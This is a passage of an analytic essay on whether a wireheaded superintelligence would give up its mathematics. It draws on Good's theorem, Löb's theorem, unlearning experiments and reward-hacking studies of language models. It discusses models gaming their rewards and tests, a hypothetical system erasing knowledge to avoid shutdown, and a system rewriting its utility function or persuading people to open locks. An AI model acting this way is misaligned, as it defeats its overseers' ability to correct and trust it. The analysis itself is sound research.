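| Confidence | 68.4 → 2.8 | 50.1 → 8.1 | 48.8 → 29.7 |

The mathematics scores are equally bad in both rows. But MMLU-Pro includes mathematics, physics and engineering, so a model that had lost its mathematics should have done much worse on that test too. The model that sought agreement lost less than one point. *Co-rewarding* suggests that it had learned to write a wrong but consistent answer in the box that the scoring program checks, while its reasoning before the answer stayed mostly sound. If so, it had probably not forgotten how to solve the problems.

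The model rewarded for confidence suffered wider damage. It learned to put nearly all its probability on a few words or symbols, and the resulting repetition spoiled its answers to other kinds of question. We can't tell from the scores whether its knowledge was gone or whether the repetition only kept the model from expressing it. Rewarding agreement can also do deeper harm than *Co-rewarding* found. Shafayat and colleagues saw nearly random text where that paper reported orderly reasoning. All these models are far smaller than today's leading systems, which might cheat more subtly and damage themselves less.

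### Where wireheading and loss of understanding meet

Wireheading and loss of understanding can happen separately. Aslanides's agent wireheads and keeps its map of the maze, while Armstrong's overgrown predictor fails to understand rocks without tampering with any reward. The two happen together when the reward depends on something the system also needs for understanding, such as a shared camera or its own beliefs. They can also happen together when a network keeps learning from a corrupted reward, because the training that raises the reward also changes the network that stores its knowledge.

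This last danger is greatest before the reward reaches its maximum. In Shafayat and colleagues' method, the strength of each update depends on the answer's advantage, which is its reward minus the model's average reward for that question. If half of the answers earn 1 and half earn 0, the average is 0.5, so the advantages are +0.5 and −0.5 and the network changes. If every answer earns 1, the average is also 1, so every advantage is 0 and the reward stops changing the network. A learning rule that didn't subtract the average could go on reinforcing whatever the system was doing.

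A system that reaches its maximum reward through thousands of small updates may therefore damage its knowledge on the way. The example system seizes its reward in one step, and under a rule like this one, the constant reward that follows would not change its knowledge of mathematics. The system would lose that knowledge only through some other cause, such as a decision to erase what it no longer used.

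## Whether a rational system would choose to give up understanding

A system that can rewrite its own reward can probably also edit its own memory, so it could decide to erase its knowledge of mathematics. Whether it has a reason to do so depends on how valuable that knowledge is to it. I. J. Good, who defined the ultraintelligent machine in 1965, proved in 1967 that the expected value of information is never negative if obtaining and using it takes no resources.

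### Good's theorem

Good considered an agent that has to choose an act and can first make an observation without losing anything by it. He proved that the agent expects to do at least as well on average by observing first as by choosing right away. The value of the information is how much better it expects to do.

Suppose a safe act yields 5, and a risky act yields 10 or 0 with equal chance. A system that chooses without knowing what the risky act will yield expects 5 from either act. A system that can work this out first takes the risky act only when it yields 10, so it expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5. The information is worth 2.5, and a system that forgot how to work it out would lose that much on average.

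The general proof is short. Let P(h, e) be the probability that hypothesis h is true and the observation gives result e, and let u(a, h) be the utility of act a if h is true. Then

S(a, e) = Σ P(h, e) × u(a, h), summed over every h,

is what act a contributes to expected utility through the cases with result e. A blind agent has to choose one act for all results, so the best it can expect is the maximum over a of Σ S(a, e), summed over e. An informed agent chooses the best act for each result separately and expects the sum over e of the maximum of S(a, e). The second figure can't be smaller, because the informed agent could always ignore what it saw and choose as the blind one does. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don’t Look Now*, compare this to taxation. A government that picks the best tax scheme for each state will raise total income at least as much as one that imposes a single scheme on the whole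 country.

Looking brings a gain unless the same act is best whatever the result. In the example, a forecast that is right 80% of the time would be worth 1.5, because the risky act is worth 8 after a good forecast and 2 after a bad one. But if the safe act were worth 9, the same forecast would be worth nothing, since the system would choose the safe act either way.

Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why we should prefer probabilities based on more evidence. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces similar arguments to Frank Ramsey and to the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, who published hers in 1931. In one of her examples, a card from an ordinary pack lies face down, and the chance that it is a court card (a jack, queen or king) is 3/13. Then we notice a mark on its back and remember that only a fifth of the marked cards are court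 cards. Both probabilities are correct given the evidence behind them, but anyone who had to bet would rather use the second.

The theorem seems to concern new evidence, whereas the system in the example would be throwing away what it already has. Good replied to a similar objection that our existing evidence is like a record, and that consulting a record is itself an observation. A system that erases its records therefore gives up observations it could later have made without using any resources.

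The theorem applies less neatly to mathematics. Standard probability theory gives every logical truth a probability of 1, so Good's ideal agent knows all of mathematics from the start and can't forget any of it. Real machines often don't know the result of a calculation until they have done it. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) calls this "computational uncertainty", and there is no complete theory of how to make decisions under it. Still, a system that assigns sensible probabilities to the possible answers can value a calculation just as it values an observation.

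### Why most goals favour knowledge

The theorem holds for any utility function, which suggests that systems with very different goals will want to know more. Stephen Omohundro, in *Paper on the Basic AI Drives* (2007), argued that goal-seeking systems will tend to model their own operation and improve themselves unless something counteracts the tendency. For example, a robot whose only goal is to win at chess has a reason to study computer science, because faster programs play better chess. Bostrom similarly expects many kinds of agent to seek better reasoning and more information. He thinks the motive would be especially strong in a system with an open-ended goal and a chance of becoming the first superintelligence.

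Knowledge that bears on many decisions is worth more than knowledge that bears on one. *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) studies this relation formally. If a system faces two separate decisions and its total payoff is the sum of the payoffs from each, the value of a piece of information is the sum of its values for each decision. Neither value can be negative, so adding a decision never makes the information less valuable. Engineers need arithmetic for nearly every decision, so a system that still had bridges to build would lose a great deal by forgetting it.

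But Bostrom doesn't expect agents to want knowledge that is useless to them. For example, if someone's probabilities are inconsistent, a bookmaker can offer a set of bets that each look favourable but together guarantee a loss. An agent that never bets would lose little this way and may not bother to correct its probabilities.

Good's proof also rests on assumptions that may not hold. Getting and using the information must take no time or other resources, and having it must not affect the events on which success depends. The agent must expect to reason well afterwards and to judge outcomes by the same standard as before. When one of these assumptions fails, a rational system can have a reason to forget.

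### The cost of keeping knowledge

Knowledge takes up memory, and storing it uses energy. Bostrom gives the example of the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock and attaches itself permanently. It then digests part of its own brain, because it no longer has to find its way anywhere.

A system that has fixed its reward at the maximum looks like a sea squirt that has settled on its rock and no longer needs most of its brain. Suppose that the safe act and the risky act now both yield a reward of 10, whatever happens. The system expects 10 with or without information, so the information has no value to it. It might seem, then, that the system would erase its mathematics to save storage.

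If the system's reward is fixed whatever happens, the memory and energy used to store its mathematics can't lower that reward, so the system gains nothing by keeping its mathematics or by erasing it. To have a reason to erase it, the system must have some use for the memory or energy this would free, such as keeping the reward running for longer, much as a sea squirt gets food by digesting its own brain. If the reward could still be lost, any knowledge that helps to guard it remains useful.

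In that case, the system would have to weigh the resources that storage uses against the chance of needing the knowledge again. Suppose storing mathematics uses 0.1 units of resources a year, and each year there is a 1% chance of an emergency in which a system without mathematics would lose 100 units. Relearning mathematics in time would use 2 units.

| Choice | Expected cost per year |
|---|---|
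| Keep mathematics | 0.1 |
| Erase it but keep the power to relearn | 0.01 × 2 = 0.02 |
| Erase it for good | 0.01 × 100 = 1 |

With these numbers, a rational system would erase its mathematics but keep the ability to relearn it. If the emergency would end before the system could relearn it, the system would keep its mathematics.

A system might also rely on someone else's knowledge. Bostrom points out that an agent with reliable expert advice may need little knowledge of its own. Ahmed and Salow defend a principle that allows for this. They argue that a rational agent will make its act *depend on* the answer to a question whenever it can do so without giving anything up, even if it never learns the answer. For example, someone could program a computer to bet on heads or tails according to a coin's material, without ever learning what the material is. A system that leaves its arithmetic to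 a calculator does much the same.

### Gandhi and the Necronomicon

One participant in the 2013 discussion imagined Gandhi having the chance to read the Necronomicon, the book of forbidden magic in H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories. The book might give him the power to help people more effectively, but it would probably also turn him evil, so the participant thought Gandhi would not read it. *The Tree of AI Alignment on Arbital* has a similar example in which Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he knows that more people would then die.

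Good's theorem doesn't apply to such a book, because the proof uses the same utility function before and after the agent learns something. An evil Gandhi would choose well by his new standards, but the present Gandhi wants to prevent those choices. A paperclip maximiser would have the same reason to avoid any subject that it expected to make it care about something else.

Another participant replied that this example assumes Gandhi knows what the book will do to him, whereas a superintelligence would not know how learning a new subject would affect it. It also can't avoid this risk by refusing to learn anything, because then it would never get better at making paperclips.

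This is a good reply to the idea that a system could avoid all dangerous knowledge, but the system can still estimate the risk. Suppose that studying a new subject would let it make 1% more paperclips, but might make it abandon paperclips altogether. If the chance of that is one in a thousand, its expected output rises to 0.999 × 1.01, or about 1.009 times its current level, so it should study the subject. If the chance is one in fifty, its expected output falls to about 0.99 times its current level, so it should not. A third participant suggested that a paperclip maximiser could avoid this risk by first working out how to build a system whose goals stay fixed as it learns, and then replacing itself with one.

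Most learning poses no such danger, because it changes a system's plans without changing its utility function. If a paperclip maximiser discovers a better source of iron, it will mine there instead, but its goal will still be to make paperclips.

The danger is also a better reason to avoid learning something new than to forget something already known. The example system has already mastered mathematics and still wants its reward. It might worry about what further research would reveal, but it could stop that research without giving up what it knows.

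### Ignorance as a defence

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit described an armed robber who enters a man's house and threatens to kill his children unless he opens the safe. The man expects the robber to kill the whole family even if he opens it, to get rid of the witnesses. So he takes a drug that makes him thoroughly irrational for a short time. Threats no longer influence him, so the robber has nothing to gain by carrying them out.

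Here the man's state of mind affects what the robber does, whereas Good's proof requires that having the information not affect the relevant events. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) notes that the guarantee fails in strategic settings for this reason. Giving up understanding in such a setting also helps only if others can tell what the agent knows. If the robber thought the man was pretending, taking the drug would not help.

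The example system might be in a similar position. Suppose people fear what it could do with mathematics, and there is a 40% chance they will switch it off, an outcome it values at 0. If it keeps its mathematics, it expects 0.6 × 7.5 = 4.5 from the choice between the safe act and the risky one. If it erases its mathematics and people leave it running, it expects 5, so it does better by erasing it. But if people suspect it has hidden a copy, it expects only 0.6 × 5 = 3. Erasing its knowledge is better only if it can prove the knowledge is gone, which means it cannot keep a secret backup.

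An agent can also gain this kind of advantage without being ignorant. Demski and colleagues discuss a puzzle called counterfactual mugging, in which a being that predicts people perfectly flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, the being asks you for $10. If it lands tails, the being gives you $100, but only if you would have paid after heads. Before the flip, being someone who pays has an expected value of 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45. Once you know the coin landed heads, paying only loses you $10, so an agent that acts on what it has learned will refuse. The being can predict this refusal, so such an agent gets nothing after tails.

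An agent of this sort would benefit from making itself unable to use the news. An agent that follows updateless decision theory doesn't need to, because it does what it would have wanted to commit to before it learned anything. It therefore pays the $10 even though it knows how the coin landed. Similarly, a man who could commit to ignoring threats, and could convince robbers of it, would not need Parfit's drug. A superintelligence may be better than people at making such commitments, and would then have less reason to forget.

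### Goals that require ignorance

So far, the system has valued knowledge only as a means. It might also care, as an end in itself, about what it does and doesn't know, as people do when they don't want to hear how a film ends. Bostrom mentions agents whose goals involve being ignorant of certain facts, and his extreme case is a mind with "an urgent desire to be stupid". LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* also lists the goal of being as unintelligent as possible among the rare exceptions to the tendency to self-improve.

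A mind that wanted to be stupid would have a good reason to erase its mathematics. If it only wanted to be stupid immediately, it would have no reason to wait. But if it wanted to be stupid for as long as possible, it would first have to make sure that nobody could restore its intelligence. That might take a great deal of planning, so it could stay brilliant for years while it prepared.

A system could also want to forget things in order to improve its experiences. In a passage Pearce quoted in the 2013 discussion, the physicist Frank Wilczek imagined a future mind that searches for its best possible states and collects them as we might collect favourite films. The joys of discovery and triumph depend on novelty, so to relive such a moment fully, the mind would have to suppress its memory of having lived it before. Wilczek thought this would suit reversible computers, which use no energy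 but can't store new memories, so a mind running on one might repeat its best moments for ever.

For example, a mind that loved proving a certain theorem might erase the proof each time to find it again. But it would have to keep the skills needed to find it. Wilczek's mind therefore has a reason to forget particular results, but not to lose its understanding of mathematics. If it skipped the proof and just replayed the feeling of triumph, it would need no mathematics at all. The example system is closer to this second case, because its reward is a number that stays at its maximum without any novelty.

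### Unmarked clocks and risky lotteries

Ahmed and Salow describe two further exceptions, in which the information is free, nobody else is watching, and the agent's goals stay the same. In the first, a clock has a single hand that can point to any of 60 positions, from 0 to 59, but no numbers on its face. Someone who glances at it can tell the hand's position only to within one place. If the hand points to 53, they learn that it points to 52, 53 or 54. Two of these numbers are even, so they become two-thirds confident that the hand points to an even number, although 53 is odd. If the hand points to an even number, they become equally confident that the number is odd.

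Now suppose that two bets are on offer, one on odd and one on even, each costing 60 cents and paying a dollar. A sensible person who doesn't look has a one-in-two chance of winning either bet, and so declines both. Anyone who looks first will buy the losing bet every time, and can work this out in advance. Good's proof applies only when the possible results of an observation never overlap, but here "52, 53 or 54" overlaps with "51, 52 or 53".

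The obvious objection is that someone who knew they had learned "52, 53 or 54" could infer that the hand points to 53, since no other position gives that result. Ahmed and Salow answer that people can have evidence without knowing exactly what their evidence is. Philosophers dispute this even for human eyesight, and it is less plausible for a machine that can read its own sensor logs. Such a machine would know exactly which reading it had received, and the readings would not overlap.

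The second exception involves people who dislike risk in a way that standard decision theory forbids. A lottery has 100 equally likely tickets, and the prizes are in millions of dollars:

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Most people prefer A to B but prefer D to C, because D is a sure million. Suppose they can first find out whether the winning ticket is one of the first eleven. If it is, the choice between A and B becomes the same as the choice between C and D, so they can no longer prefer A in one and D in the other. In at least one of the two choices, learning more would leave them willing to take the gamble they now reject, so they may prefer not to know. A system that maximises expected utility never has these preferences. Ahmed and Salow add that many decision theories for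 agents with imprecise probabilities, such as "somewhere between 20% and 60%", allow similar exceptions.

Neither exception gives the example system much reason to erase mathematics. Both concern whether to look at one piece of evidence, and a system would need its mathematics to recognise such a case.

### Successors with weaker mathematics

A system might also lose some of its mathematics while trying to improve itself. In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied a system that acts only when it can prove that the action is safe. Before it rewrites itself or builds a successor, it must prove that the successor will act safely. The successor will act on its own proofs, and the first system can't foresee them all, so the first system needs a general proof that whatever the successor proves is true.

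A system with consistent mathematics can't prove that all the conclusions of that mathematics are true, so it can't prove this about a rewritten version of itself that uses the same mathematics. This follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955, which applies to any consistent mathematical theory that includes ordinary arithmetic. If such a theory can prove "if there is a proof of S in this theory, then S is true" for some statement S, it can also prove S itself. A theory that could prove this about every statement could therefore prove every statement, including 0 = 1. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that a machine about to rewrite its code can't even confirm that its reasoning before the change was sound.

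However, the system can prove that a weaker theory is reliable. Call ordinary arithmetic T0. Let T1 be T0 plus the assumption that everything T0 proves is true, let T2 be T1 plus the same assumption about T1, and so on. A system that uses T100 can approve a successor that uses T99, which can approve one that uses T98. After a hundred generations, the successor uses T0 and can't approve any further change.

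A superintelligence would lose only a very narrow part of its mathematics in this step-by-step decline. The last successor lacks a series of assumptions about which proofs it can rely on, but it still has all of ordinary arithmetic and could check the load on a bridge. A system that foresaw the decline might also refuse to rewrite itself, or stop insisting on proof. People, for example, trust their arithmetic without having proved that it is reliable, and they pass it on to their children without losing any of it.

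Later work has found several ways around the problem. *Paradoxes of rational agency* proposes letting the successor think but not act. In a self-modifying machine, this could mean limiting which parts of its code it may rewrite. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when they describe agents that reason about themselves, and offers two that don't. Demski and colleagues build on Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for reasoning with probabilities. A system that only needs to be confident in its successor may not have to weaken its mathematics.

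They sketch proofs that some agents of this kind would see no advantage in modifying themselves. In the simplest proof, an agent following updateless decision theory chooses a single plan covering every situation. Suppose one plan has a robot rewire itself with a soldering iron, and another has it only pretend to do so and then behave exactly as the rewired robot would. If utility depends only on outward behaviour, the two plans are equally good, so the robot never needs to rewire itself to get the best result.

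In practice, a powerful system can't plan for every situation in advance, so Demski and colleagues also consider an agent that makes one decision at a time. The proof then needs stronger assumptions. Each modification can change only one of the agent's responses, and the agent must know how good its best later choice will be before it knows what that choice is. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. *Tiling Without Omniscience*, a set of research notes, relaxes the second assumption. If the agent's estimate is slightly wrong, self-modification can look better than it is by at most the size of the error. The error therefore has to shrink towards zero as the agent learns, but the notes don't show that it will.

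The assumption that only outward behaviour matters also excludes some of the best reasons for forgetting. It is false if storing knowledge takes a lot of resources, or if people will switch off any system that knows too much. The proofs also show only that the agent never strictly prefers to change itself, so it may be indifferent. A system that gets the maximum reward whatever it does has no reason to erase its knowledge of mathematics or to object if something else erases it.

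## Whether one ability can be removed and the rest kept

A system that discarded its mathematics because it saw no reason to keep it might lose other abilities too. Richens and colleagues' theorem implies that a broadly competent agent can't lose its whole picture of the world, but it doesn't show which single fields the agent could do without. Researchers can study what a language model loses along with one subject by disabling part of a trained model, or by training a new one without any text on that subject. Doctors have similar evidence from people with brain injuries.

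### Cutting mathematics out of a trained model

A language model stores what it has learned in its parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. In *Math Neurosurgery*, Christ, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) looked for parameters that matter for mathematics and for little else, in five models with one to eight billion parameters each. They scored each parameter by multiplying its size by the strength of the signal it receives and adding up the products over 500 sample problems. They listed the top scorers for school word problems, crossed off any that also scored highly for reading or general knowledge, and set those left on the list to zero.

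The models could no longer solve the word problems, but their reading comprehension and general knowledge fell only about as much as when the researchers zeroed the same number of parameters at random. When the researchers zeroed all the top-scoring parameters, including those that other tasks also need, the models lost their other abilities too. These models therefore use some parameters only for mathematics and many others for both mathematics and other tasks, and the method removes only the first group.

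*LLM Parameters for Math Across Languages* (2026) reports the same pattern in later models, but also shows that scores can depend on how a test is marked. Suppressing about 16,000 parameters in one model substantially raised its score on English word problems, but the score hardly rose when the same test was marked a second way. The model had probably begun to write its answers in the expected format, without getting better at mathematics.

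In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tried to stop OLMo-2 7B from reciting memorised passages and unintentionally damaged its arithmetic. They estimated how much the model's errors on ordinary text would grow if its parameters shifted in different directions. On average, errors grow more for directions that many kinds of text rely on than for those that serve only a few passages. They removed the directions with the least effect from three of the model's 32 layers, the stages through which it processes text. The share of a set of memorised passages that the model recited exactly fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. Other scores changed as follows.

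| Test | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| School word problems (GSM8K) | 67.5 | 44.7 |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2 | 11.6 |
| Counting objects | 62.4 | 39.6 |
| Trivia from memory | 78.0 | 64.8 |
| Science questions with the key fact supplied | 88.8 | 89.4 |
| True-or-false logic expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 |
| Logical deduction about three objects | 56.4 | 60.8 |
| Harder exam: mathematics | 23.4 | 15.8 |
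| Harder exam: business | 26.1 | 20.4 |
| Harder exam: physics | 23.6 | 19.9 |
| Harder exam: computer science | 26.1 | 26.3 |

The edited model lost arithmetic but kept its ability to reason logically, which even improved slightly. In one word problem about sheep, it wrote out the same correct steps as before but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. The example system would be much like this if it forgot arithmetic but could still draw conclusions.

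Scores in physics and business also fell, as we would expect if those subjects depend on calculation. But the edit also weakened the model's memory for facts, so the loss of arithmetic may not explain the whole decline. The engineering score fell by less than a point, but this is weak evidence that engineering doesn't need arithmetic, because the model had answered only 15% of the engineering questions correctly before the edit, and guessing would have earned it about 10%.

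### Where the boundaries lie

Logic and arithmetic look less separate in a larger experiment. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), Han, Andreas and colleagues studied six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks. They wrote pairs of nearly identical problems, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, and estimated how much each neuron (a small unit of the network) contributed to the difference in the answers. Then they took the 0.1% of neurons that contributed most on one task. While the model worked on a problem from another task, they replaced those neurons' activity with what it would have been for the other problem in the pair.

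| Neurons disrupted | Loss of accuracy on other tasks of the same kind | Loss on tasks of other kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

So a model could lose much of its formal reasoning and still judge what floats or who is angry. But Han and colleagues count arithmetic, logic and code together as formal reasoning. About two-thirds of the task pairs behind the 32.0% figure combine different types, such as arithmetic with logic, so some of the damage almost certainly spread from one type to another.

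The two experiments are compatible if arithmetic uses some machinery of its own and some that it shares with logic. Merullo and colleagues removed directions that the model uses for few kinds of text, which would mostly spare shared machinery. Han and colleagues disrupted whatever mattered most to a task, whether or not other tasks used it. If so, the example system could erase its arithmetic and keep its logic only through the first, narrower kind of removal.

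Mathematics also seems to rely on some of the same neurons as programming. *Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026) reports that silencing the neurons most specific to code lowered three small models' mathematics scores by 16 to 24 percentage points, even though the problems were written in English, not code. Silencing the neurons most specific to a single subject did no more harm than silencing random neurons, so this method could not remove an individual subject.

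Removing a whole layer is cruder. According to *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026), a model that loses a single layer can become very bad at word problems and programming but mostly keep its ability to summarize news stories. Some of the damaged models failed at sums as simple as (7 + 5) − 6. In *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* (2025), removing the most important layers lowered mathematics scores by 60 to 80%, but trivia recall by at most 10 to 30%. Mathematics may be more fragile than other abilities because one wrong step can make the answer wrong, whereas a summary can still be usable with one clumsy sentence.

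The same reasoning suggests that short tests understate the harm to other abilities. In Han and colleagues' tasks, the model only has to predict what comes next. A system that gets each step right 99.9% of the time has about a 90% chance of finishing a 100-step project without a mistake. If losing mathematics lowers its reliability to 97% per step, a drop that would look minor on a test, that chance falls to about 5%. A system that checks its work would do better, but checking often requires arithmetic.

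All these models are far weaker than a superintelligence, and the pattern may change with ability. GPT-2, an old model that could not do the reasoning tasks, showed a division between language and everything else but no clear divisions among the kinds of reasoning. More capable models may therefore keep their abilities more separate, although a comparison with one weak model is little evidence of a trend.

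### Training a model without a subject

Training a model without material on a subject tests whether its other abilities can develop without that knowledge. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, leaving out text related to biological weapons. Their strictest filter removed every document with at least two terms from a blocklist, or 8 to 9% of the documents. Filtering lowered accuracy on questions about biological threats from 36.3% to 24.4%, about the level of guessing, when the models judged each possible answer separately. General knowledge scores fell from 44.9% to 43.2%, and scores for common sense and reading comprehension changed by less than one point.

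The filtered models lacked facts about biological threats, but they did well on questions on the subject when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer. A superintelligence that had erased a body of facts could similarly look them up, provided it still understood what it read.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text from models' training data. Their largest models scored near chance on medical licensing and entrance exams, and one said that bone cysts are a type of bacteria. When only medical words and phrases were removed, rather than whole documents, the models became slightly worse at biology but no worse at the other sciences or the humanities.

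These results show that a model can do without a field that supports few others. Medicine and the study of dangerous viruses, like the map of Paris, support less other knowledge than arithmetic does. Arithmetic would also be much harder to filter out, because recipes, news reports and history books all contain sums and totals. If a model learned from such text that three eggs and two eggs make five, its training would still have included arithmetic.

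Engineers can also prepare for a removal during training. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reserved part of a small network for biology while training it on Wikipedia. Articles that a classifier had confidently labelled as biology could change only the reserved part, and the researchers switched that part off while training the network on other articles. After training, they set the reserved part to zero. The network lost much of its biology, and learning everything else took only about 6% more computing. How cleanly a subject can be removed from a system therefore depends partly on how the system was trained.

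### How quickly the knowledge returns

Removing knowledge from a finished model is called unlearning. An engineer usually trains the model further until it fails questions on the unwanted subject. The knowledge may still be in the model but unused, and retraining the model on the subject helps to show whether it was deleted.

*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes two unlearning methods that reduced the model Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the unwanted subject to near chance. After some retraining, that accuracy rose by 27.8 points for one method and 26.9 for the other. In most of the models tested, accuracy recovered most with the methods that had looked most successful. A cruder method, which trains the model to do badly on the unwanted material, also reduced Zephyr's general accuracy to 26.3%. Retraining on the unwanted subject raised general accuracy to 54.5%, so it was partly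 repairing broader damage to the model.

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) finds that training a model on harmless, unrelated text can restore material it had forgotten. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), models that had unlearned both hazardous biology and computer hacking recovered some of their knowledge of hacking when researchers retrained them on biology. Biology papers don't teach hacking, so that knowledge must have survived somewhere in the network.

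Models that never learned the subject take longer to teach than models that have unlearned it. In Shilov and colleagues' tests on small models, the one that had unlearned biology needed 13 million tokens of biology text to match an ordinary model, while those trained without biology needed 85 to 92 million. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models still resisted learning about biological threats after 300 million tokens of text on the subject. However, Marosi and Antal (2026) point out in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* that this was only 0.055% of the text originally used to train those models.

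Marosi and Antal's experiments show why fast learning alone can mislead a tester. They trained models to predict moves in chess games but gave them no feedback on replies to check, when a player must rescue the king. Once this feedback was included, the most advanced models learned the skill with at most 0.1 to 0.8% of the data that an untrained model needed, or 3 to 7.5% counting a warm-up phase. They had never been taught to answer a check, so they could not have been remembering how. They had already learned how the pieces move and which squares are dangerous, which was most of what they needed.

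To confirm this, Marosi and Antal scrambled the correct replies according to a fixed code. An untrained model learned the scrambled rule about as easily as the real one. The chess models needed 2.4 to 16 times as much data for the scrambled rule, because their knowledge of chess no longer helped.

They also compared these models with ones that had learned to answer checks and then lost the skill. From the same starting level, the models that had never been taught needed 5 to 20 times as much data to learn it. The difference was clearest when training resumed with no feedback on checks. Within 12 steps, models that had unlearned the skill by the crude method put 81 to 91% of their probability on legal replies rather than on moves that left the king in danger. In models that had never had the skill, this figure changed by less than three percentage points.

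To tell whether a system has deleted an ability or only stopped using it, a tester should first teach it something else. If its arithmetic returns while it is learning French, the arithmetic was probably there all along. If the arithmetic returns only when the system is taught arithmetic, the system has probably deleted it but kept the ability to relearn it. By this standard, much of what researchers call unlearning resembles disuse.

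None of these experiments removed the ability to relearn, which in present models lies largely in the training software outside the network. A superintelligence that ran its own training could delete that software too, but if it kept the software, it might recover a lost field very quickly. Marosi and Antal's largest models, which had 7 billion parameters and no training on naming countries' capitals, needed less training to learn the capitals as they improved at everything else. At three successive points in its training, one model needed 15%, 11% and then 1.8% as much as an untrained model.

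### Models trained on rewards they can exploit

An ability can decline without anyone removing it if a system can earn its reward without using it. *Countdown-Code* (2026) tracks how often models actually solve their tasks while they learn to cheat. In two models, genuine success stopped improving when the cheating began, and in two others it fell. This fits Africa and Ting's finding that accuracy stagnated in a model that set its own reward. Here too, a model may stop showing a skill without having lost it. The scores also cover only the task on which the model cheated, so they don't show whether its other abilities declined.

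*SpecBench* (2026) gives programming agents built on models of varying general ability a set of tests they can see, then scores them again on tests they can't. Nearly all the models pass the visible tests, but weaker models do much worse on the hidden ones. The gap is smaller for stronger models, though even the best have one. So a model can exploit its tests and still be very capable. Because the comparison is between different models, it doesn't show what exploiting a reward does to a single model over time.

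### What brain injuries show

People can lose mathematical ability too. Brain damage can cause acalculia, the loss of the ability to calculate, which *Lesion-symptom mapping reveals differential relationships between language and precise versus approximate numeracy* reports in roughly 30% of stroke survivors. *Cognitive Rehabilitation of Acquired Calculation Disturbances* distinguishes primary acalculia, in which patients no longer understand numbers, from secondary acalculia, in which they fail at sums because of damage to language, attention or some other ability. A language model that gets a sum wrong because it can't understand the question has something like secondary acalculia.

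Some patients can still reason after losing arithmetic facts. *The componential nature of arithmetical cognition*, a review, describes a patient with semantic dementia, a disease that destroys general knowledge. The patient had severe difficulty with arithmetic facts but still understood quantities and was outstanding at Sudoku, which uses digits but requires only logic. Merullo and colleagues' edited model was also poor at arithmetic, with its logic intact.

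The same review describes a patient with Broca's aphasia, which makes speech slow and difficult, who could recall few arithmetic facts but was excellent at working them out from others. Such a patient might not remember 6 + 7 but could work it out from 6 + 6. This case is evidence against the view, held by doctors before the twentieth century's first studies of acalculia, that trouble with calculation is part of the loss of language. But patients with the worst language loss, who can neither speak nor understand, also tend to have the worst trouble with numbers.

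A patient who has clearly lost one ability and kept another is stronger evidence than a patient who has lost both. A stroke damages whatever tissue loses its blood supply, so two abilities can disappear together just because they rely on neighbouring parts of the brain. But if one ability survives the loss of the other, it can't depend on the one that is gone. This shows only that an adult can keep the surviving ability, not that a child could learn it without the other. For the example system, though, what matters is whether an ability can be kept.

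The sense of rough quantity may be harder to remove on its own. *The role of the intraparietal sulcus in numeracy* reviews patients with damage to the parietal lobe, near the top and back of the brain. Of the eight whose injury involved the intraparietal sulcus, a groove in that lobe, four could still judge approximate amounts and calculate, and the other four were impaired at both. Eight patients are too few to show that calculation depends on the sense of rough quantity, and one injury could have damaged both abilities separately. But if calculation does depend on that sense, a system that erased it could not preserve its arithmetic just by keeping the multiplication tables.

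## Whether a wireheaded superintelligence would stay capable and dangerous

We can learn from experiments on models and patients which abilities might survive without mathematics, but not which ones a wireheaded system would have a reason to keep. That depends on what it still has to do once its reward is at the maximum. If it has nothing left to do, it would be harmless however much it still understood. If it has to defend its reward, it may need most of what it knows, and the obvious threat to that reward is the people who could switch the system off.

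### The case that it would do nothing

Menezes (2016), in *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually*, argues that any superintelligence people design will end up inert. The argument has five steps:

1. A designed system acts to raise its utility, as measured by a function that its designers chose.
2. That function, or the means of consulting it, must be part of the program that runs the system.
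3. A superintelligence can defeat any protection a human designer can think of, so sooner or later it will be able to rewrite the function.
4. The best rewrite makes utility infinite whatever happens.
5. After that, no action is better than any other, so the system does nothing.

Menezes illustrates this with a puzzle in which eight numbered tiles slide around a grid of nine cells. The utility is 100 − n if the tiles are in order after n moves, and −n otherwise. The example takes two moves to solve, so the highest possible utility is 98. But if the program can also rewrite its utility function, one branch of its search leads to infinite utility with the tiles still out of order.

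Step 3 needs more support, because greater intelligence doesn't make every contest winnable. Even a superintelligence can't beat a competent player at noughts and crosses. But a program on a real computer has many ways around a lock, including persuading someone to open it, so Menezes may well be right in practice.

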